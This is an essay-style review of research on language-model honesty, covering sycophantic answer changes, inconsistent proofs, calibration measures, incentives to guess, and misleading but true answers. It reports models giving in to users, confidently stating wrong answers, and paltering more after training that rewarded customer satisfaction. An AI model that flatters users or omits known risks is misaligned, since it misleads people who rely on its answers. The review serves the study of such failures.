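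Making models resist every challenge to their answers would be a poor solution. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilie and others in which models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when the evidence called for it. Au and Noronha had some success with an instruction telling models that a philosophical argument about truth or selfhood is not in itself a reason to revise a factual claim. This seems the right sort of instruction, because it rules out a bad reason for changing an answer without ruling out good ones. Au and Noronha warn that stronger methods, which act on a model's internal processing, might also make it resist legitimate correction. Asking models to reason step by step before replying sometimes made matters worse, because they went over both sides of the dispute and moved towards the user's position.

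### Contradictions that nobody asked for

Models also contradict themselves when they are under no pressure. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check logical proofs in a very simple notation, so that a program could find the first real error in each. They noticed that models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when asked about it separately. For example, a model might infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" in a proof, but correctly call that inference invalid when asked about it alone.

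The Epistemic Stability Index, introduced in May 2026, measures how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgements about what follows from what. Even the best models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well. Models also sometimes reversed their verdict partway through an output, or gave an explanation that contradicted itself.

This failing is different from sycophancy and in some ways more forgivable. Human mathematicians make slips in long proofs that they would spot at once in a single line, and nobody concludes that they are insincere or don't believe in logic. They were committed to the correct rule but failed to apply it. The same may be true of the models, and a fair test would be to show a model its own faulty step and see whether it withdraws the step or defends it. But someone who reads only the proof still gets a step that the model would have rejected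 if asked.

### Was it ever a commitment?

A chatbot might tell one user that the supermarket closes at eight and another, who sounded as though he hoped for six, that it closes at six. This doesn't by itself show that it was never committed to either answer. A witness who changes her story to please each policeman was committed to the first version when she gave it, which is why the police can fault her for changing it. Her obligation to stand by it comes from the practice of testifying, and she has it whether or not she is disposed to keep it.

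If nobody can hold a model to its word in this way, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, its commitment can consist only in how it behaves. Whether a changed answer counts against that commitment then depends on why it changed. It doesn't if the evidence has changed, or if the question has, since two users may have different supermarkets in mind. But if the answer changes to suit the user's hopes, the model was not committed to it even in this limited sense. A committed model should also give consistent answers when only the wording changes. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, which found that large models answered fairly consistently when researchers rephrased or translated questions on simple topics, but less consistently on controversial ones.

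The models that agreed that the Earth is flat had firmly denied it at the start of each conversation, and would have denied it again in a new one. They hadn't learned anything or changed permanently. MASK defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently under neutral conditions, so agreeing on the eighth turn looks more like giving in than changing its mind. On well-known facts, then, models do seem to have beliefs they can state sincerely, but they lack the firmness to keep stating them.

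The case is different when a model's neutral answers themselves vary with the wording of the question. The model can't be insincere about such a question, because it has no settled answer to depart from, but it can still reply flatly and confidently. When it does, I think the charge of bullshit is mostly deserved.

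## Does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A chatbot with no settled view of when a shop closes can still help by saying so. "Eight, I think, but I'm not sure" gives a shopper a reason to check before setting out. But the hedge is useful only if the model expresses less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Researchers test this by collecting a confidence figure with every answer, marking the answers, and comparing confidence with accuracy.

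### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

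ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and aₖ and cₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer, pᵢ, and the outcome, oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

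Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which has a simple interpretation. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

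AUROC = (H + T / 2) / P

P is the number of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, H is the number of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number in which both answers have the same confidence. A perfect signal scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5.

Suppose four models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

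| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 60% on every right answer, 50% on every wrong one | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly but always gives 90% confidence is overconfident by 20 points. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 25, or 0.25 per answer. A model with the same accuracy that always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. But someone who asks it about a drug dose learns only how often it is right overall, not how likely it is to be right about that dose.

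The model in the last row has by far the worst calibration, but a hearer who notices that it says 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong can sort its answers perfectly. Miscalibration of this kind is fairly easy to repair. With enough marked answers, engineers can replace each stated figure with the accuracy that usually goes with it, turning the first model's 90% into 70%, for example. But a replacement that keeps the figures in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can't improve the model's discrimination. A hearer needs discrimination to tell right answers from wrong ones, and calibration to take the figures at face value.

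The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it equals miscalibration minus resolution (roughly, discrimination) plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes are. That last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all four cases. Miscalibration adds 0.04 to the first model's score, and resolution subtracts 0.06 from the third's.

### Where the figure comes from

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways to get a confidence figure from a model, using the question of who directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did, and record its answer, such as "75%". They can also ask the model 100 times who directed the film, and use the share of answers that name Fincher. If the model names him 95 times, they take its confidence to be about 95%, and if it says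 Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, about 40%. Finally, they can ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film, and read off the probability that the model gives to the word "True".

Users normally see only the model's text. Measuring confidence by counting repeated answers takes many runs, and many chatbots don't show the probabilities of their words. These ways of measuring confidence can also give different results. A model might name the same wrong director every time but, when asked, state only 60% confidence.

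### Keeling and Street's doubts

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model are usually making literal claims about its credences. They think it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences. But they argue that even if models do, none of the three methods is a secure way to find out what they are.

They object that the model samples its stated confidence just as it samples every other word. It may output 75% on one try and 90% on the next, so whether the figure matches its credence is a matter of chance.

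Repeating the question deals with that problem but introduces another. How much the answers vary depends partly on settings that the user or operator chooses. One is the temperature, T, which converts the model's raw score xₖ for each possible next word into a probability:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the probabilities of words, and a high one reduces them. If a model choosing between two names gives one of them a probability of 80% at T = 1, that probability rises to 94% at T = 0.5 and falls to 67% at T = 2. Whatever the model believes has not changed, but a researcher who measured confidence by counting answers would report three different levels. Operators can also have the program discard all but the most likely words, which can make almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street accept that researchers can avoid these distortions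 by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding nothing, but they find no account of why the frequency of an answer should reveal how strongly the model believes it.

The probabilities of words raise a different difficulty, because credences are about propositions. A model can agree that Fincher directed the film by saying "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so a researcher should add up the probabilities of all such words. Some probability goes to irrelevant words like "triangle", so she might also divide by the total for all the words that affirm or deny:

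credence = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)]

But this formula ignores answers like "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. The probabilities also change when a researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing.

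### How much do the doubts matter?

The objection to stated confidence seems the weakest of these. Bathroom scales that vary by half a kilo between weighings still give a good idea of a person's weight. Similarly, if a model states a figure between 93% and 97% on nearly every try, a single figure will usually be close to the rest, and researchers can measure how much the figures vary. Keeling and Street themselves suggest that people's reports of confidence probably work in a similar way.

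One could also reply that a confidence figure doesn't need to measure a belief. If a shopper wants to know how likely it is that the shop closes at eight, a figure that tracks this is useful to him however it was produced. Keeling and Street reject this view as an account of what researchers are trying to do, because many researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states. They quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who pointed out in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The shopper would be no worse off if it were, but sincerity requires a speaker to say what she takes to be true, and an imitated "80%" would not report anything the model takes to be true.

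Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define "intrinsic uncertainty" as how likely a model is to give conflicting answers if asked again. This definition treats the variation among answers as the uncertainty itself, so no one has to show that this variation reveals a hidden belief. Researchers must still choose a temperature, and they can no longer assume that a model with low intrinsic uncertainty believes anything. These limitations seem acceptable for judging whether hearers can use what a model says about its confidence.

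### Why training and scoring reward guessing

In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Some birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, and could easily not have appeared at all. Their share therefore gives an estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, of how many birthdays the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The model still gives definite dates, because it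 has learned that people state birthdays that way.

Some researchers conclude that models can never stop hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinated. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible if declining to answer counts as failing to match the truth, because a model could then fail on some inputs without making anything up.

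Post-training could help by teaching models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers try to do well on encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess is worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but may still score it below a decent answer that contains invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that training on human ratings has a similar effect, for much the same reason DeVilling gave.

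Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering with confidence p is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected value when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

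| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure should answer in the first two cases and decline in the others. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it without asking the model for a confidence figure, by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model's errors fall as they should.

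School examiners have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in stating the threshold openly and building it into the main benchmarks. Without a stated threshold, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does may each be right by a different standard, so ranking them mostly reflects the examiner's preference. But the penalty only encourages a model to decline when it is unsure, so a model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers will lose points whether it answers or declines.

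### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, uses a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that deducts points for wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

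Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November. The other figures here come from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Guessed, out of the questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
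| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These are large differences between models released around the same time. Two models might each answer 65 questions out of 100 correctly. If one guesses at the 59% rate on the other 35, it gives about 21 wrong answers, and 76% of the answers it gives are right. If the other guesses at the 4% rate, it gives one or two wrong answers, and 98% of its answers are right. Both models know the same amount, but the second is a much better source for someone who can't check the answers.

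A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%. It declined 99% of the questions it didn't get right, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A model can also combine high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it had the highest accuracy of any model and a hallucination rate of 88%. GPT-6.2 Astra likewise came second for accuracy in November.

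The rate also doesn't measure calibration, since it depends only on whether the model answered, not on how sure it sounded. A wrong date counts as a guess whether the model states it flatly or adds "I'm really not certain." Correct answers count as knowledge even when they are lucky guesses.

Developers seem able to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The rate later rose to 59%, which suggests that this progress could be lost.

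The firm's own scoring now gives developers some reason to care. In its overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and not guessing counts for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Under these weights, answering one more question raises its expected score only if it has at least a 78% chance of being right. That is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, except that the threshold depends on how the model does on the other questions, and nobody tells the model what it is. The same index also includes HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that scores only whether each answer is correct, so guessing still raises a model's expected score there.

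### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

Yona and colleagues argue that most recent gains in accuracy have come from teaching models more facts, and few from teaching them which facts they don't know. They suspect the second task is difficult because models often lack the information needed to separate true answers from false ones.

Their main evidence is a review of how well confidence signals have performed on realistic factual questions. Most AUROC values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One set of experiments, with 30 combinations of model and task, averaged 0.79. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, where many of the facts are obscure.

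The model in the third row of the first table also had an AUROC of 0.79. If it answered only when it was 90% sure, its error rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but it would withhold 16 of its 70 right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss became negligible only above 0.95, which no method they knew of had reached on questions that depend on knowledge.

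Much of this evidence is about older models, and OpenAI's gains between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are hard to reconcile with it. If a model starts declining many of the questions it used to get wrong, and its accuracy doesn't suffer, it must either be better at recognizing which questions it would get wrong or have learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it now withholds. The published figures don't show which. To find out, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers a model loses at each error rate. Better recognition would shift this curve, whereas greater caution would only move the model along it.

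Yona and colleagues doubt that discrimination will improve enough, so they propose that models hedge instead of declining to answer. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, withholding them all throws away the 60% that are right. A hedge such as "I think it's 1912, but I'm not sure" gives the user the answer and warns that it may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge wouldn't count.

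One goal for a model is faithful uncertainty, meaning that its words match its intrinsic uncertainty. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might give a different one. This goal is easier to reach than truth because it only requires the model's words to match its own uncertainty. But it has a serious limitation for hearers. A steady model, which always answers the same 90 questions correctly and the same ten wrongly, could faithfully say "I'm confident" all 100 times, and its user would not know which ten answers to doubt.

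Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can prevent. That seems right as far as honesty goes. A witness who is sincerely certain of something false has not misled anyone about her state of mind. But a hearer deciding how far to rely on her answer cares about her state of mind only as a guide to the facts. Faithful uncertainty therefore helps him most with models whose errors show up as different answers on repeated tries.

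### When nobody can know the answer

On some questions, a trustworthy speaker can only say that she is uncertain. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 leading models whether particular share prices would be higher ten trading days later. Such movements are close to a coin toss, and the dates fell after the models' training had ended, so no model could have learned the results in training. Each model could give a probability, search the web for current information, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable.

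The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, models answered 36.8% of the time with a panel full of invented numbers, 37.6% with a real panel, and 24.5% with a much sparser display. So the models seem to have responded to the panel's look of expertise and not to its information.

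Calibration error can vary greatly with the number of bins used to group the probabilities. For the 257 probabilities that the models gave with the full panel, it was 0.079 with five bins, which looks respectable, but 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with 15. The likely reason is that the models were wrong in both directions. When they put the chance of a rise at 55–65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time, and when they put it at 35–45%, it rose 66.7% of the time. With five equal bins, many of these opposite errors fall in the 40–60% bin and cancel out. The same cancellation can affect the model that says 60% when right and 50% when wrong. Its calibration error is 0.43 if the two figures fall in separate bins, but 0.13 if they share one.

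Measures that don't use bins give clearer evidence. The Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 the models would have got by giving 50% every time. Miscalibration added 0.039 to the score, and resolution subtracted only 0.008. The AUROC was 0.346, so given one price that rose and one that didn't, the models usually assigned the higher probability to the one that didn't. Yet the average stated probability was 49.1%, close to the 50.6% of cases in which prices rose, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed these problems.

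These results don't show that models' confidence generally points the wrong way. Aggarwal chose the questions because they were unpredictable, and the probabilities concern only 40 cases. The models also agreed with one another 90% of the time, mostly because they expected recent trends to continue, so a few market reversals could have made them all wrong at once. The rise in answering is also less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the answers stayed close to 50%, and a client who hears "about 55%" has not been badly misled. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, the figure with the full panel is 7.5%, not 54.0%.

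The models could recognise that a question was unknowable when asked to check. Told to decide first whether the question was knowable, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time with the full panel, and after saying so they almost never gave a probability. In a separate test with six models, the advantage they claimed to have over chance separated answerable questions from unknowable ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The models didn't make full use of this signal, since a simple cut-off on the claimed advantage sorted 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for their own decisions about whether to answer.

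This also makes it harder to identify a model's credences. Keeling and Street note that many economists define credences by the choices a person makes, though they don't think researchers mean this when they talk about models. Under that definition, the panel greatly changed the models' credences, because it changed whether they answered. But the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. A user would therefore judge the model's confidence differently depending on whether they looked only at its stated probability or only at its decision to answer.

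### Wording that sounds surer than the number

Most people never see a chatbot's confidence as a number. They judge it from phrases such as "it is clear that" or "this may be", which may not match the number the model would give if asked. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measured this mismatch using political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. GPT-4 decided whether each claim was true, explained its decision and gave a score for its uncertainty. The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o, which they had trained on examples rated by people, to rate how assertive each explanation sounded.

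GPT-4's wording only weakly reflected its certainty. The rank correlation between the certainty and assertiveness scores was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The certainty scores varied widely, but the assertiveness scores clustered in the middle, so the explanations sounded much the same whether GPT-4 was sure or not. When it was unsure, it tended to sound surer than it should have.

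Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 467 Americans to rate how assertive the explanations were, and these ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones. Among the explanations in the survey, the correlation between certainty and the automatic ratings was close to zero. That figure overstates the mismatch, because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version for the survey. The rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty, which weakened any existing correlation.

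The study's "internal certainty" was a score that GPT-4 stated and the researchers then adjusted to fit its accuracy on other claims. The mismatch is therefore between the model's number and its prose, and doesn't by itself show that the prose misrepresents a hidden state. It is a problem for hearers either way. If the number is the better guide to accuracy, they would do well to ask for it, and if neither is any good, they need to know that. In earlier work from 2024, Yona and other colleagues compared models' wording with the variation among repeated answers, which avoided relying on a model's own number. They also found that models tended to sound decisive when their answers conflicted. Whether people notice the difference between "may be" and "is", and how much weight they give it, is a separate question.

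### Training models to state confidence better

Some of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy seems to arise during post-training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. Yona and colleagues cite several other studies that suggest the same pattern. If so, developers may need to preserve the calibration a model already has rather than create it from nothing.

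Training a model on examples of good hedging can backfire. Suppose one example answers a question about a minor poet's birthplace with "I don't know." If the model knows the birthplace, the example teaches it to deny knowledge it has. An example that flatly states something the model doesn't know teaches it to bluff. The right response depends on what the model knows, which changes during training, so a fixed set of examples can't be right throughout.

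Yona and colleagues mention an experiment in which Joglekar and others trained models to confess when they had broken rules. The models learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations, plausibly because a model can report only what it has some way of detecting. Yona and colleagues are more encouraged by findings that models that reason at length before answering express their confidence better, even though such models sometimes hallucinate more.

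Aggarwal's study reports results for two remedies. One was to add a paragraph to the prompt telling the models to judge whether a question was knowable before answering it, which cut how often they answered from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so the paragraph's content mattered, not just its presence. The other remedy was to train a small model, with three billion parameters, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After training, the model gave no probabilities for the original 40 share prices. It also declined most unknowable questions about cryptocurrency, sport and the weather, while still answering nearly all the questions that could be answered from the data provided.

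The training worked only when the model had room to reason before replying. When the required format left no room, the model often went back to answering unknowable questions. In one run of a slightly different version of the training, it answered all 48 of them and attached a probability to each. This matters in practice because software that passes a model's answers to another program often requires short replies in a fixed format.

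A model may also learn to hedge in ways that don't reflect how reliable its answers are. Yona and colleagues describe a model that hedges whenever a question names an obscure person, however much information it has about them. It would look well calibrated on a typical test, since models are wrong more often about obscure people. But it would hedge about a minor poet's birthplace even if her biography had appeared many times in its training data, and it would give a wrong birthplace for a famous poet with complete confidence.

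## Is a language model a competent communicator?

A model could know exactly how reliable its answers are and still mislead people, as the mountain guide misled the family in trainers. A competent communicator works out what the hearer wants to know, tells him enough without burying the answer in detail, avoids suggesting anything false, and lets him know how far he can rely on her. Chatbots write fluently whether or not they do any of this, so their fluency is a poor guide to their competence.

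### A true answer that misleads

Paul Grice viewed conversation as cooperation, and Almotahari uses this view to deny that chatbots assert anything. Under Grice's four maxims of cooperation, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

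Listeners usually assume that a speaker follows these maxims, and they draw conclusions from what she leaves out. In an example from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." Betsy would presumably have said if it had gone well, so the listener infers that it was dull. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

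The same reasoning can mislead a hearer. Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot whether a certain fund would be a good place for the house deposit she will need next spring. It replies, "The fund has returned 8% a year on average over the past decade. More than 50,000 of our customers invest in it. You can withdraw your money on any working day." Every sentence is true, but the fund lost a third of its value in one of those years, and the chatbot had the figures. She assumes that anyone who knew of a serious risk to her deposit would have mentioned it, so she concludes that there isn't one.

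Each sentence of the answer satisfies the maxim of quality, but the answer as a whole breaks the maxim of quantity. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this paltering and gives the example of a model that praised a fund's strong past returns without mentioning the high risks. A calibration test would not detect this fault, because the chatbot could be rightly certain of everything it said.

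A test of the maxims can also easily overlook whether answers are correct. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses a model to judge whether answers follow each maxim, but under quality the model considers only whether an answer seems genuine and reliable. That may be reasonable for a study of style, but an answer that seems reliable and isn't is especially dangerous for someone deciding what to believe.

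### Can training encourage paltering?

Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated shopping assistants. An assistant could see some or all of the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices and had to ask about the rest. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying the customer right away. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, but paltering rose by 57.8%.

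Paltering also did more harm after the training. It lowered the value of the customer's eventual choice by 0.89 on the study's scale, up from 0.49 before. That was a larger drop than unsupported claims, vague qualifiers or empty rhetoric caused. This makes sense if customers can't easily spot an omission, since they will then reward the misleading reply and act on it.

The increase was much smaller, 7.9%, in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, so the shopping result may depend on how strongly the set-up rewarded good news. The Llama models are also old and small. Another model did the labelling. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges' agreement with one another was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People may find paltering hard to recognise partly because they have to know what the speaker left out.

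### Monti's argument from Habermas

A speaker who follows Grice's maxims chooses her words with the listener's purposes in mind. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots only appear to do this. The argument draws on Jürgen Habermas, who adapted Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language (competence) and using it (performance). For Habermas, communicative competence is the know-how that lets people speak to one another to reach an understanding.

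On this account, a speaker makes three claims that her hearer may challenge: that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she is sincere. A doctor who tells a patient to stop drinking claims that alcohol is harming him, that she is in a position to tell him so, and that she means it. These claims depend on her relations to the world, to other people and to her own inner life. They also depend on a background she shares with the patient, which Habermas calls the lifeworld.

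Monti argues that chatbots give a communicative performance but lack full communicative competence, which requires relations to the world, to society and to one's own inner states. A chatbot's factual claims are connected to the world only statistically, through what other people wrote. The chatbot isn't a member of society alongside its users, and it has no inner states to be sincere about. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines" and denies that they are communicative agents, because an agent can examine the norms she follows and change them for good reasons. If developers ban certain words, Monti says, a chatbot can't contest the ban and revise it.

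Parts of Monti's argument seem hasty. A chatbot with a search tool doesn't depend only on old text, even if it lacks first-hand experience. Monti also assumes that models have no inner states, although tests like MASK can at least compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. But Monti is mainly concerned with moral and political argument, in which people work out together what they want and how to live, and there it does matter whether the other party can be persuaded of anything.

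Someone who only wants to know when the supermarket closes needs much less from a chatbot. Its answer has to depend on the facts, which a search tool can achieve, and it has to report what its information supports. It doesn't need an inner life, and it needs to be the person's equal only if they later want to blame it for a wrong answer.

Two of the missing abilities do matter to him, though. The guide could have looked at the family's shoes, but a chatbot often can't see its user's situation and has to ask about it. The other is the ability to question instructions. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot never to mention product recalls. A human assistant might quietly warn a customer anyway, but a chatbot that obeys will leave him thinking his kettle is safe. As Monti notes, developers often don't disclose such rules.

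Monti thinks that chatbots could come closer to real dialogue by showing the sources behind a statement, because this would treat users as people who are owed an explanation. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, points out that a chatbot's account of its sources can be as unreliable as the claim those sources are meant to support. A link the user can open is therefore more useful than a description of where the claim came from. Schlangen also observes that unsupported confidence does less harm when the claim is soon tested. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code straight away will often discover the mistake, but the woman with the house deposit may not discover hers until spring.

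### Do models ask, and do they tell?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) compared what people and models did in real conversations. People were three times as likely as models to clarify something and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request. Some of this difference is natural, since the user is the one who wants something. But the paper also used about 1,800 tasks taken from such conversations to test whether models ask questions when they need to and answer directly when they don't, and most of the leading models of the time struggled.

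More conversation doesn't necessarily help language models communicate. *MT-PingEval* (2026) tests them on games in which each player has information that the other lacks, varying the number of turns while keeping the total amount of text fixed. The models generally failed to improve with more turns and often got worse, even though the extra turns gave them more chances to find out what their partners needed. They used up words on needless apologies and uncritical agreement. In a game about guessing images, people used far less text than the models and were more accurate.

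*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) connected such failures to Grice's maxims. Three director models each saw one side of a toy-block structure. A fourth model, the builder, had 20 turns to reproduce it from their instructions, usually starting from a partly finished board.

A single builder that could see every side and had a tool that suggested correct moves ended with 92% to 93% of the blocks in place. When the builder had to work with directors, it ended with only 40% to 46%, a gain of 10 to 16 percentage points over the starting position, although every model could still see all the sides. The loss of the tool may explain some of this drop, so it would be wrong to blame all of it on poor communication. When each director could see only its own side and GPT-4.1-mini was the builder, the average gain was at most 8.7 points.

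Inaccurate descriptions of blocks led to more failed moves, as did irrelevant instructions, which some directors gave about a side that was already complete. Long messages from one director model confused GPT-4.1-mini but had no clear effect on the newer GPT-5.4-mini, and giving two instructions at once made almost no difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that breaking the maxim of quality does the most damage, followed by relation, quantity and manner. However, they rank the maxims by statistical significance, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect.

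GPT-5.4-mini could often find a legal move even when a director had described a block inaccurately, but not necessarily the move the director's information called for. People may do something similar when they fill the gaps in a chatbot's answer with sensible guesses. The experiment doesn't test this, since all the listeners were fairly small models.

Models also have trouble adjusting to an audience even when told who it is. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked them to answer the same questions for increasingly expert readers. One measure of complexity changed in the right direction in only 32% of GPT-5.1's responses when the readers ranged from a college student to a senior researcher, and in 51% when they ranged from a child to an expert. *ELI-Why* (2025) similarly concluded, partly from two studies with human readers, that telling a model who its readers are may not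 be enough. Complexity is only a rough measure of whether an answer suits someone, but these results suggest that users should not expect a model to adapt fully just because they have described themselves.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the listener's

Even a well-judged answer can mislead a hearer who trusts it too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely answers from three models were to be right. The participants saw each question with a model's answer and usually an explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants never saw the models' own confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities the models assigned to words.

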